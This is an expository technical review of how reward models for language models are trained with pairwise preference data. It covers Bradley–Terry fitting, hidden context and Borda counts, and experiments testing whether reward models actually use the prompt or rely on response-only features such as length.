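The margin of a pair, meaning the true gap between its two responses, strongly affects how much data a reward model needs. The model ranks a pair correctly as long as its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap, so a rough estimate is enough when the margin is large.

The other is connectivity, or how well the comparisons link the responses. Suppose labelers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D would leave the fit unchanged, so the data can't determine whether A is better than C. One comparison between B and C would link the two groups. Ordinary preference data never links answers to different prompts, which is why c(x) stays free.

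For neural networks, Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity by considering every two score functions the network could represent. They divide the average squared difference between the two functions' gaps on training pairs by the variance of the difference between their scores on test responses to the same prompt. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio. A value near zero means that two functions can agree on the training pairs while disagreeing about the test responses. With high probability, and for any threshold k above zero,

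accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − D · (complexity term) / (k² · connectivity),

where D is a constant and the complexity term shrinks as the number of training pairs grows. This version of the bound assumes that the network can represent the true score.

The two properties can conflict. Pairs of an excellent and a terrible answer have large margins but leave the middle of the range poorly linked. A larger N has this effect in the best-of-N setting. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller N when generating responses is the bottleneck.

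To see whether connectivity matters for real data, the team trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. Each model was a linear layer on top of the fixed representations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the models on prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, with labels from a strong reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test data (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
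|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but beat the two datasets that concentrate on safety, apparently because its comparisons covered more of what the test required. However, there were only four datasets, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because it matched the test. PKU-SafeRLHF also did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite lower connectivity. The table's margins are calculated from the learned scores because the true scores are unknown.

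### Most responses appear in only one comparison

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Sun, Shen and Ton contrast reward modelling with the usual use of the Bradley–Terry model, ranking competitors who meet many times. Chatbot Arena had compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model, which is ample for estimating 130 scores. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in one pair, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N. A dataset of 100,000 responses would therefore have 50,000 comparisons but need more than a million.

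A reward model can work with so little data because it learns one function for scoring all responses instead of estimating each score separately. It turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the function maps that embedding to a score. If the function is linear, training amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings. A comparison of two answers about tax then affects the score of every answer with a similar embedding, including answers no labeler has seen.

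Sun and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on comparisons can recover the true score differences as the number of comparisons grows. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding. If the embedding loses the difference between a correct proof and a subtly broken one, no number of labels can restore it. The scores of new responses therefore depend on both the embedding and the comparisons.

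Because a reward model scores all responses with one function, it can even contradict a unanimous preference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on how training combines conflicting preferences, presents a theorem showing that this can happen in linear reward models with fixed embeddings. In some cases, every annotator prefers one response, but the best-fitting model scores the other higher because other comparisons have more influence on the shared parameters. The theorem does not show that such cases are common.

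#### Order consistency

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model's scores need only put any two prompt-response pairs in the same order as the true reward, which they call order consistency, and that the model doesn't need accurate probabilities. Order consistency is enough for best-of-N, but not for reinforcement learning.

Since nobody observes the true reward, developers can only measure agreement with labels. High agreement with the labels provably implies high agreement with the true order if labelers are more reliable when the true gap is larger. But the proof requires the model to agree with more than 85% of the labels. InstructGPT's reward model reached only about 72%, which is close to the highest agreement possible with such labels, so the guarantee doesn't cover ordinary human data.

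Order consistency also suggests a simpler training method, in which a classifier takes one prompt and response at a time and predicts whether the response was chosen or rejected. The score is the predicted log-odds that the response was chosen. With one chosen and one rejected response per pair, the ideal classifier's score is log[p₊(y | x)/p₋(y | x)], with no free constant. A score of zero therefore means that labelers chose the response as often as they rejected it. The response may still be unacceptable, since a bad response can score zero if it was compared with equally bad ones.

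In more than 12,000 experimental runs with six language models, the classifiers usually selected better responses than Bradley–Terry models, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The labels came from existing reward models, with simulated errors added, so the results don't show how well either method works with the errors people make.

#### Comparing answers to different prompts

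The same team proposed having labelers compare answers to different prompts. Such comparisons link the prompts and could determine the constant c(x), but the team argued for them as a way to get more accurate labels. Two answers to the same prompt from the same model are often about equally good, and labelers make more mistakes when the gap is small. Answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average, because some prompts are harder than others.

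Comparing answers to different prompts can make labels substantially more accurate. In an example where the quality of answers to each prompt follows a bell curve, labelers pick the better of two answers to the same prompt 67.5% of the time. If average quality varies across prompts as much as quality varies within a prompt, the variance doubles, and the same labelers would be right on 72.5% of pairs drawn from different prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that using such pairs never lowers the expected label quality when the distribution of answer quality is symmetric, has a single peak, and has the same shape for every prompt.

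In their experiments, reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt comparisons selected better responses than those trained on the same number of ordinary comparisons. The advantage was largest when the two answers in each ordinary pair were of similar quality, and such pairs often produced reward models that brought no improvement. The advantage shrank when each ordinary pair consisted of the best and worst of ten answers. Randomly sampled pairs, the realistic case, had quality gaps about as small as those in the similar-quality pairs.

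The labels again came from reward models, which is a serious limitation here. A reward model scores any response to any prompt, so it can compare a poem with a tax calculation. But if it learned from pairs of responses to the same prompt, as most do, how high it scores one prompt's responses relative to another's is arbitrary. If people labeled the pairs instead, they would have to decide what makes a good poem better than a good calculation. That requires a common standard, and the reason for using comparisons instead of ratings was to avoid needing one.

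### Hidden context and the Borda count

The labels may also depend on something the reward model never sees, such as who the labeler was, what instructions they received, or their mood at the time. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. Since the model must give each response one score, training has to combine conflicting preferences into that score.

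With unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and freedom to give each response any score, a reward model trained on chosen and rejected responses provably ranks them by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the other responses. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that also covers uneven sampling, with the average weighted by how often each response occurs in the data. At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to each score is zero, so the model's predicted average win rate for each response equals the actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

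Suppose visitors to a town ask an assistant how to reach the castle. Answer A gives the quickest way, up a flight of steps. Answer B adds a step-free route. Answer C contains the same information as B in more words. Of the people comparing the answers, 60% can climb steps and 40% can't, but the prompt doesn't indicate which group each person is in.

| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Borda count |
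|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: steps only | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| B: both routes | 9 | 10 | 9.4 | 0.70 |
| C: both routes, wordier | 8 | 9 | 8.4 | 0.20 |

Labelers choose A over B 60% of the time, so if the data contains only A and B, the best fit scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. This is the wrong order by average value, because a slight preference counts as much as a vital one. Adding C reverses the order of A and B, although nobody's opinion of either has changed. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. If every pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The model then predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do, and it still ranks A above C, although C is worth more on average.

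Near-duplicates such as B and C are common because a language model often words the same answer in many ways. The number of near-duplicates in the data can alter the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though developers must first decide how to measure closeness.

No method of fitting the same data can always recover the average value. If the 60% had found B useless and the 40% had barely minded the steps, the votes between A and B would have been the same, but A would have had the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this impossibility in general. They also show that the ranking does match average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Even when the two differ, the Borda count has an advantage, because following average value can let a few people with extreme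 preferences decide the outcome. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each person for more than one comparison can reveal more about how preferences vary.

Groups can also have preferences that no ranking captures. Suppose a third of labelers rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each labeler is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes that a policy that always gives the answer with the highest Borda count represents such a group poorly. Nash learning from human feedback instead compares whole policies and can produce a mixture of answers.

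#### Two measured effects

HH-RLHF combines Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. A reward model trained on both is not given the criterion behind each label, so the criterion is hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on one or both sets of pairs on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful response. The model trained only on harmlessness pairs scored the harmful response above a safe one for 3.7% of the prompts. The figure was 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness pairs and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

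They then trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each response, with conflicting labels producing a wide range. Ranking responses by the low end of the range reduced the failures to 13.4% in the better of two versions. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on both. This method doesn't require a record of which criterion each labeler used.

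In the second case, the hidden context is the event that the labels describe. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that predicted what would happen when a simulated robot pushed a cube. Its estimates of accident risk were off by only 2.4 percentage points on new layouts. The team then trained it further on comparisons from a truthful judge, which saw what had happened and picked the closer of two descriptions. Bradley–Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulated cases for the same situation.

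An outcome wins such a comparison when it resembles what happened more than its rival does, so an outcome that never occurs can still win often. More comparisons didn't help, because the distorted probabilities gave a lower loss than accurate ones. Training on the same comparisons with a loss that accounted for the judge's rule kept the misplaced probability below 1.4 points. Even the ranking of outcomes differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 situations, because the candidates weren't drawn uniformly.

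This was one simulated task with one model and one judge, and reward models don't usually have to predict events. But it shows how treating preference scores as absolute measurements can lead to errors. With a safety threshold set before the extra training, the robot wrongly refused to push in about 13% of situations, up from 1.7%. Resetting the threshold removed most of the loss, but that required the true outcome frequencies that the comparisons were supposed to replace.

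## Why the pairwise loss lets a reward model ignore the prompt

Premise 3 is that the score reflects how well a response fits its prompt. Mao and colleagues argue that training with the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't have to teach a reward model to use the prompt, even though the prompt appears in the loss. On almost any ordinary preference dataset, the model can lower the loss by using only the responses.

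### How a score can fit the data without the prompt

The loss falls whenever the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. A language model can write so many responses that the same pair almost never appears with two prompts, except for very short answers such as "Yes" and "No". The data therefore don't show which of the two responses labelers would have chosen for a different prompt. If the reward model can widen the gap using the responses alone, no training pair penalises it for ignoring the prompt.

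Suppose a reward model r fits the data, and each response y appears with only one prompt, x_y. Define a new score s(y) = r(x_y, y). This score takes only the response as input, yet it gives every training response the same score as r did, so the gaps between chosen and rejected scores are identical, and so is the loss. Adding more data of the same kind can't make the loss lower for r than for s.

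A neural network wouldn't normally learn such a lookup table, but it can learn features of responses that also work on new pairs. The sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" reveals the question it answers, and a model that knows geography can tell that it is true without seeing the prompt. Held-out pairs from the same dataset don't expose the problem, because each also comes with a single prompt.

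Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had made a similar argument in causal terms in *RRM*. A label can depend on how well each response serves the prompt, or on an artifact, which is a feature of the responses alone, such as length or bold type. Both responses in a training pair are normally on topic, so relevance seldom decides the label. If the chosen response is longer in 80% of pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by scoring responses on length alone.

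They also prove that training can't always determine whether an artifact affects the labels. The proof uses an extreme case in which the artifact and the true quality are perfectly correlated, so either one predicts the labels equally well. With a weaker correlation, the pairs where the two disagree provide some information. In the 80% example, a model that uses only which response is longer minimizes its loss by scoring the longer one higher by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Its average loss is then 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The 20% of pairs it gets wrong still push it to learn something better, but that could be another feature of the responses.

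A label records which response won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the model has to make up for this by finding patterns across many similar pairs. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) list "causal misidentification" among the persistent problems of reward modelling, and contrast the assumptions needed for reliable generalisation with how developers usually collect data.

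### The same answers under opposite instructions

Suppose two prompts request an explanation of how vaccines work, but the first adds "answer in one sentence" and the second adds "explain in detail". Labelers compare the same two answers, one short and one long, under both prompts. They prefer the short answer for the first prompt and the long answer for the second.

A score that ignores the prompt gives the long answer the same advantage g over the short one under both prompts. If g is positive, the score ranks the answers wrongly for the one-sentence prompt, and if g is negative, it ranks them wrongly for the detailed one. The total loss over the two pairs is −log σ(g) − log σ(−g), which is lowest at g = 0, where the loss is 0.69 per pair, no better than guessing. A reward model that uses the instruction can have a gap of 3 in the right direction for both prompts, for a loss of 0.05 per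 pair. Training on data like this would therefore strongly penalise ignoring the prompt.

Ordinary datasets rarely contain such cases. The two instructions would usually come with different pairs of answers. A rule that always favours the longer answer would still get one pair wrong, but a score based on other features of the responses could get both right. If most prompts in the dataset suit long answers, even the length rule will rarely be wrong.

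Researchers have therefore built such cases. Mao and colleagues copied pairs from the SHP dataset, reversed their labels, and added an instruction to make the response as long or as short as possible, so that the originally rejected response became the right choice. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 20,000 examples in which the preference between two responses reverses with the context. In one example, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One context calls for verified nutritional and historical facts, and the other calls for the effect on the food industry.

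In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses in different styles for each task, and gave each response a prompt that makes it the best of the four. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way every time, so it would pick the right one 25% of the time and get 50% of pairs right. The best results among 24 reward models on these two measures were 49.3% and 70.0%, which suggests that these models use the prompt but often not enough.

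### When a preference can ignore the prompt

The prompt-free reward, r_free, is the part of a score that depends only on the response, so r_free(x₁, y) = r_free(x₂, y) for any response y and any two prompts x₁ and x₂. The prompt-related reward is the rest of the score, which depends on both the prompt and the response.

Some preferences should not depend on the prompt. Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it is meant to apply in all conceivable circumstances. A preference for fluent text over garbled text is nearly basic, although a user could ask for garbled text as a joke. A preference for long answers is not basic, because many users want short ones. Pitis and colleagues suspect that most choices labelers make are non-basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is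 a doctor, and the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on where the user lives.

A preference that doesn't depend on the prompt is legitimate if it holds for nearly all the prompts the reward model will be used on. It is a shortcut if it predicts the training labels but isn't what makes a response good. The same preference can be either, depending on what the reward model is used for. For example, favouring short responses is reasonable for a reward model that scores only newspaper headlines, but not for one that scores a general assistant's answers.

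### Splitting the reward gap

Mao and colleagues propose a way to measure how much of a reward gap is prompt-free. They assume that the two parts of the score add up:

r(x, y) = r_related(x, y) + r_free(y).

For a given pair of responses, let Δr(x) be the reward gap under prompt x, and let d be the prompt-free gap, which Mao and colleagues describe in their conference talk slides as the reward model's preference when the prompt is unknown. They describe the prompt-related gap, Δr(x) − d, as what the prompt adds.

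The equation alone doesn't determine d, because any amount can move from one part to the other without changing the total. If we set d to the difference between the two responses' average scores over many prompts, a few extreme scores can dominate it. In the team's example, the first response scores 1,000,000 and the second 0 under 0.1% of prompts, while under all the others the first scores 0 and the second 1. The first response averages 1,000 and the second 0.999, although the second is better under 99.9% of prompts. Scores for different prompts can also include different arbitrary constants, so their average may mean little.

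#### The conditions on the split

The team therefore works with preferences instead of scores. They define four random labels, each favouring either the first or the second response in a pair.

| Label | Probability of favouring the first response | What the label reflects |
|---|---|---|
| W | σ(Δr(x)) | The whole reward gap |
| W̃ | The average of σ(Δr(x)) over prompts | The preference with the prompt hidden |
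| Z | σ(Δr(x) − d) | The prompt-related gap |
| Z̃ | σ(d) | The prompt-free gap |

The conditions use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It equals H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and it is zero when the variables are independent. A good split should satisfy

MI(Z; W̃) = 0 and MI(Z̃; W̃) = MI(Z̃; W).

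The equation for Z means the prompt-related label contains no information about the preference when the prompt is hidden. The equation for Z̃ means the prompt-free label contains no more information about the full preference than about the preference with the prompt hidden, so it contains nothing from the prompt.

These conditions also allow a useless split, in which d is minus infinity for every pair and every prompt-related gap is therefore plus infinity. Z then always favours the first response and Z̃ always favours the second. A label that never changes carries no information, so all the mutual information terms are zero. To exclude this case, the team looks for a split that meets the conditions and maximises the entropy of Z, which is highest when Z favours each response with probability 1/2.

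They prove that a simple rule achieves this. For each pair, choose d so that

E[σ(Δr(x) − d)] = 1/2,

where E is the average over prompts that fit the pair. Once d is subtracted, the reward model has no preference on average between the two responses when the prompt is hidden. Z is then equally likely to favour either response whatever the pair, so knowing the responses doesn't help to predict it. The condition on Z̃ holds because d depends only on the responses. Other splits can reach the same maximum, because departures from 1/2 on different pairs can cancel out, but this rule has the advantage of treating each pair separately.

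#### A worked example

In the vaccine example, let the gap be the long answer's score minus the short answer's. Suppose a reward model gives a gap of 3 under "explain in detail" and −1 under "answer in one sentence", and both prompts are equally likely. The solution is d = 1. Subtracting it leaves prompt-related gaps of 2 and −2, which correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, with an average of 0.50. The reward model ranks the answers correctly under both prompts but has a prompt-free preference of 1 for the long answer.

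If we add a third equally likely prompt, "reply in under twenty words", also with a gap of −1, d is about −0.02. This is almost neutral, although the mean gap of 0.33 suggests that the model still favours long answers.

| Gaps under equally likely prompts | Mean gap | Prompt-free gap d |
|---|---|---|
| 3, −1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3, −1, −1 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| 10, −1, −1 | 2.67 | 0.10 |

Raising the largest gap from 3 to 10 hardly changes d, because the logistic function is already close to 1 at a gap of 3. In the example with a score of 1,000,000, d is about −1, which correctly favours the second response.

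There is no simple formula for d in general, but a binary search finds it quickly. The average of σ(Δr(x) − d) falls as d rises, so exactly one value of d gives 1/2. If all scores lie between 0 and 4, d must lie between −4 and 4. For gaps of 3 and −1, the midpoint of this range, 0, gives an average of 0.61, which is too high, so d must be above 0. The next midpoint, 2, gives 0.39, so d must be below 2. The midpoint after that, 1, gives exactly 0.50. In general, 13 halvings would narrow the range to less than 0.001. The method needs no additional model, and the reward model needs to score the two responses only once under each prompt.

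#### Which prompts to average over

The average should give more weight to prompts that are more likely to have produced the pair. By Bayes' rule, the probability of prompt x given the two responses is

P(x | y₁, y₂) = P(x) · P(y₁, y₂ | x) / P(y₁, y₂).

The team uses importance sampling, drawing prompts from the dataset and weighting each one by P(y₁, y₂ | x), the probability of generating both responses from that prompt. If a developer's own language model wrote the responses independently, the weight is the product of the probabilities of all their tokens. For other datasets, the team approximates the weights by giving the original prompt a fixed weight p and dividing the remaining 1 − p equally among K − 1 other prompts.

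The choice of p can change the result completely. Suppose the gap is 3 under the original prompt and −1 under each of four other prompts.

| Weight p on the original prompt | Prompt-free gap d |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (all prompts equal) | −0.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.79 |
| 1 | 3.00 |

With p = 1, the method counts the whole gap as prompt-free, although the reward model reverses its preference under every other prompt. Mao and colleagues call this a pessimistic estimate. If only one prompt fits the responses, they can't use another prompt to confirm that the preference depends on the prompt, so they assume it doesn't.

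Exact weights can lead to almost the same result. A detailed answer about vaccines is extremely unlikely as a response to a request for a cake recipe, so nearly all the weight goes to the original prompt and others very close to it. A lower p includes more varied prompts, but both responses may be irrelevant to them, and it is unclear which of two irrelevant responses a good reward model should prefer. d is therefore more useful for comparing pairs under the same weights than as an absolute measure of how much a reward model ignores the prompt.

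### Limits of the decomposition

Mao and colleagues consider the additive form their main limitation. A reward model's preference for length, for example, might multiply the rest of the score instead of adding a fixed bonus. If doubling an answer's length doubled its score, an answer that fits the prompt might gain 1.0 (from 1.0 to 2.0), while one that doesn't might gain only 0.1 (from 0.1 to 0.2). No single prompt-free bonus could describe both gains. Because the calculated parts may not match the true ones, the team doesn't use the prompt-related part as a score on its own.

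They tested how much this matters with a simulated reward that multiplied a length factor by a prompt-related factor. The method couldn't recover the true parts of the reward, but it still gave smaller prompt-free gaps to most pairs in which the chosen answer was shorter, as it should when the reward favours length. This approximate ordering is enough for the team's training algorithm, which prioritises pairs with small prompt-free gaps.

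The method is also limited to scalar reward models. A generative reward model that compares two responses may change its preference when their order changes, which makes the gap hard to interpret. The implicit reward of a DPO policy depends on the ratio of two probabilities, which can be very unstable when a response doesn't belong to the prompt.

The prompt-free gap also doesn't distinguish shortcuts from legitimate preferences. A reward model should score garbled text below fluent text whatever the prompt, which gives it a large prompt-free gap on such pairs. Mao and colleagues treat a large gap in either direction as a sign of prejudice. That is reasonable if most such gaps come from features like length, but the decomposition can't show whether they do.

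### Whether a pretrained model would ignore the prompt

The loss allows a reward model to ignore the prompt, but training may not produce such a model. Most reward models start as language models, which have already learned to predict each word from the text before it. The internal representation used to compute the score therefore contains information about the prompt from the start, and training may well teach the model to use it.

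Research on an older task supports this objection. In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In SNLI, a large dataset for this task, the wording of the hypothesis often reveals the answer. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained the language model RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone, and it answered 70% of test questions correctly. When trained on both sentences, it answered 91% correctly.

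They then edited the context in 600 examples from SNLI and a related dataset to change the right answer, but kept the sentence that had been enough on its own to guess the original answer. The model trained on the full input was right 75% to 90% of the time on all but one type of edit, where it scored 42%. It had mostly learned to use the context, although it could have done well on the training data without it.

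Later results were more mixed. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) tested models on ten datasets covering four tasks. They replaced one part of an input with the matching part of another example and checked whether the model changed its answer. How much models relied on shortcuts depended mainly on the dataset. When GPT-3 saw more examples of the task, it became more accurate but less attentive to the full input. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is using all the relevant parts of its input.

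Reward models may be more likely to ignore the prompt than SNLI models were to ignore the premise. Using the premise raised accuracy on SNLI by 21 percentage points. Preference labels are noisier, which lowers the maximum accuracy a reward model can reach. If features of the responses alone bring a reward model close to that maximum, using the prompt would add little accuracy.

Learning one feature can also slow the learning of others. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) studied this effect in networks trained with cross-entropy, the family of losses that includes the Bradley–Terry loss. When a network learns one feature quickly, it soon classifies many examples correctly, and those examples provide little gradient for learning anything else. If length alone lets a reward model score the chosen response well above the rejected one, the model learns little about the prompt from that pair. In one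 experiment with points on a plane, a slight shift in the data let a network separate two classes using only their horizontal position. It then ignored the vertical position, and neither longer training nor several standard remedies changed this.

The paper proves the effect only for simplified networks and doesn't test reward models. It notes that learning fewer features can reduce overfitting if the dominant feature remains reliable on new data. In a reward model, fluency would remain reliable but length would not. Pretraining doesn't rule out neglect of the prompt. When Mao and colleagues replaced the original prompts with random ones, the reward gaps of QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong open reward model, stayed centred around their original values.

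## Experiments on how much reward models use the prompt

The Bradley–Terry loss allows a reward model to ignore the prompt, but only experiments can show whether real reward models do. Most of these experiments keep the responses fixed, change or remove the prompt, and measure how the scores change. Some track the score of a single response and others the gap between the scores of two responses, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

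### Random prompts

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B on pairs of chosen and rejected responses from two of its training datasets, replacing each pair's prompt with a random one from the same dataset. The gaps between the two responses' rewards stayed centred near their original values. If the gaps came from how well each response answered its prompt, they should have shrunk when neither response answered the new prompt.

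The result is hard to interpret because it is unclear which of two irrelevant responses a reward model should prefer. A labeler who had to choose would probably pick the clearer and more accurate one. The model had also seen these pairs in training and may have partly memorised which response won.

A reward gap also doesn't show changes that affect both scores equally. Suppose two answers about vaccines score 4 and 2 under their own prompt, and −2 and −4 under a request for a cake recipe. Both scores fell by 6 because the answers don't match the new prompt, but the gap is still 2.

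*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out this limitation and measures single responses instead. It scores each response from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings, under its own prompt and under four random prompts from the same dataset. It also uses a language model to write three related prompts for each original that ask for something else. The table gives the average drop in score, in standard deviations of each model's ordinary scores.

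| Reward model | Own prompt scores highest of five | Drop under random prompts | Drop under related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 99% | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 3.60 | 2.55 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 99% | 3.25 | 2.16 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 99% | 3.65 | 1.90 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 94% | 3.37 | 1.77 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 88% | 1.09 | 1.08 |

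Random guessing would rank the response's own prompt first 20% of the time. All six models do better than this, so they use the prompt. Replacing the prompt with even a related one lowers the score by more than one standard deviation.

A response might score higher under its own prompt only because the arbitrary constant for that prompt is high. To check this, the team replaced every response with the same stock reply, which thanked the user and promised to help. The original prompt then beat the random prompts no more often than chance. For two of the six models, it still beat the related prompts more often than chance, so part of the drop those models showed with related prompts comes from the prompts themselves.

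The size of the drop also depended on formatting. Leaving out the end-of-text marker reduced the drop under random prompts by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four models. A small formatting error in a test could therefore make a reward model look much less sensitive to the prompt than it is.

### Shortened conversations

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama-3.1-8B reward model on HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. They then deleted more and more of the context (all the text before the response, including earlier turns and the user's latest message). With the full context, the model chose the preferred response in 72.0% of validation pairs.

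| Share of the context removed | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to rely mostly on the response. But they deleted text from the start of the conversation, so the user's latest message often remained. In a conversation of 500 tokens, the last 10% is 50 tokens, enough to hold most questions. They also found that the text needed to judge a response tends to come near the end of the context. Performance fell by 3.5 percentage points when they removed the first 90% and by another 6.6 when they removed the next 7%, as one would expect if the model relied on the latest message.

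The result with 97% of the tokens removed is better evidence that the model can predict labels without the prompt. Only 15 tokens of a 500-token conversation would remain, yet accuracy was almost 12 points above guessing. Features of the responses therefore predict many of the labels in this dataset, which is an assumption of the argument about the pairwise loss.

Earlier turns can still affect the score. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept only the last user message, the score of the final response moved by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations in all 17 models they tested. On HH-RLHF, these changes may rarely affect which response scores higher.

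#### Attention weights

Dou and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens. The reward model computes its score at the last token, so they measured how that token's attention was divided among the parts of the input. Depending on the layer, 60% to 89% went to the special tokens that mark where the text and its parts begin and end, 5% to 22% to the context, and 6% to 20% to the response.

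These figures are indirect evidence, and a low weight on the prompt doesn't establish that the prompt has little influence on the score. The context received about as much attention as the response, though it is often longer. Language models also commonly give large attention weights to special tokens that carry little meaning. And information from the prompt can reach the last token through the response, because each response token can draw on the prompt in earlier layers.

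Editing the context tests its influence on the score more directly. The team took responses that the reward model had correctly scored highly, then rewrote the context by hand so that the responses no longer suited it. The scores stayed relatively high, and in the paper's main illustration the score rose slightly, from 2.87 to 2.95. These are a few selected cases, so they show that the failure happens but not how often. Dou and colleagues responded with a training method that increases attention to the relevant parts of the context.

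### Deleted and swapped maths questions

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran similar tests on four reward models for mathematics. One model scores a finished solution, and the other three score each step. For those three, the team used the score of the last step. The researchers deleted the question, replaced it with another, or changed its numbers at random.

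In tests with one of the models and 32 solutions per question, deleting the question generally changed the scores least. Swapping questions changed them more, and changing the numbers had the largest effect, especially on a set of grade-school problems.

The team also used the reward models to pick the best of eight solutions. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over four benchmarks. The Skywork models chose among solutions from a strong 7-billion-parameter math model, and the Llama models among those from a much weaker 1-billion-parameter general model.

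| Reward model | No selection | Question intact | Question deleted | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters, scores steps | 64.4% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 65.2% |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters, scores steps | 64.4% | 66.7% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, scores the finished solution | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, scores steps | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

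Relative to the gain from selection, the effect of deleting the question looks larger than Xu and colleagues suggest when they call it minor. Selection with the Llama model that scores finished solutions raised accuracy by 10.4 points with the question and by 7.4 points without it, so deleting the question removed more than a quarter of the benefit. Selection with the Skywork models improved accuracy so little that differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

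Swapping the questions removed the whole benefit for three of the four models. If they had been ignoring the question, giving them the wrong one would have done no more harm than leaving it out.

The team concludes that the models judge whether a text is consistent, not whether the solution is right. But a written solution usually repeats the numbers in the question, so a good judge could check much of the working without seeing the question. Changing the numbers should also affect the score, because a solution that was right for the old numbers is usually wrong for the new ones. The team measured only how far each score moved, not whether it moved in the right direction.

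These models were trained to predict whether a single solution was correct, so a reward model can learn to rely heavily on the response even without training on preference pairs.

### Prompts that decide which response is better

When a test deletes or swaps a prompt, the correct new score is often unclear. Tests avoid this problem when they change the prompt so that the correct ranking of two responses reverses, because the correct ranking is known for each prompt.

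In Pitis and colleagues' pairs of responses, the context decides which response is better. Without that context, scalar reward models were right 51% to 52% of the time, little better than guessing. UltraRM, a scalar model with 13 billion parameters, reached 87.6% when a sentence stated what the response should do. Its accuracy fell to 77.3% when the context instead described the user's situation, from which the user's preference had to be inferred. In a small check, people chose the intended response 97% of the time when given the stated criterion and 95% when given the situation.

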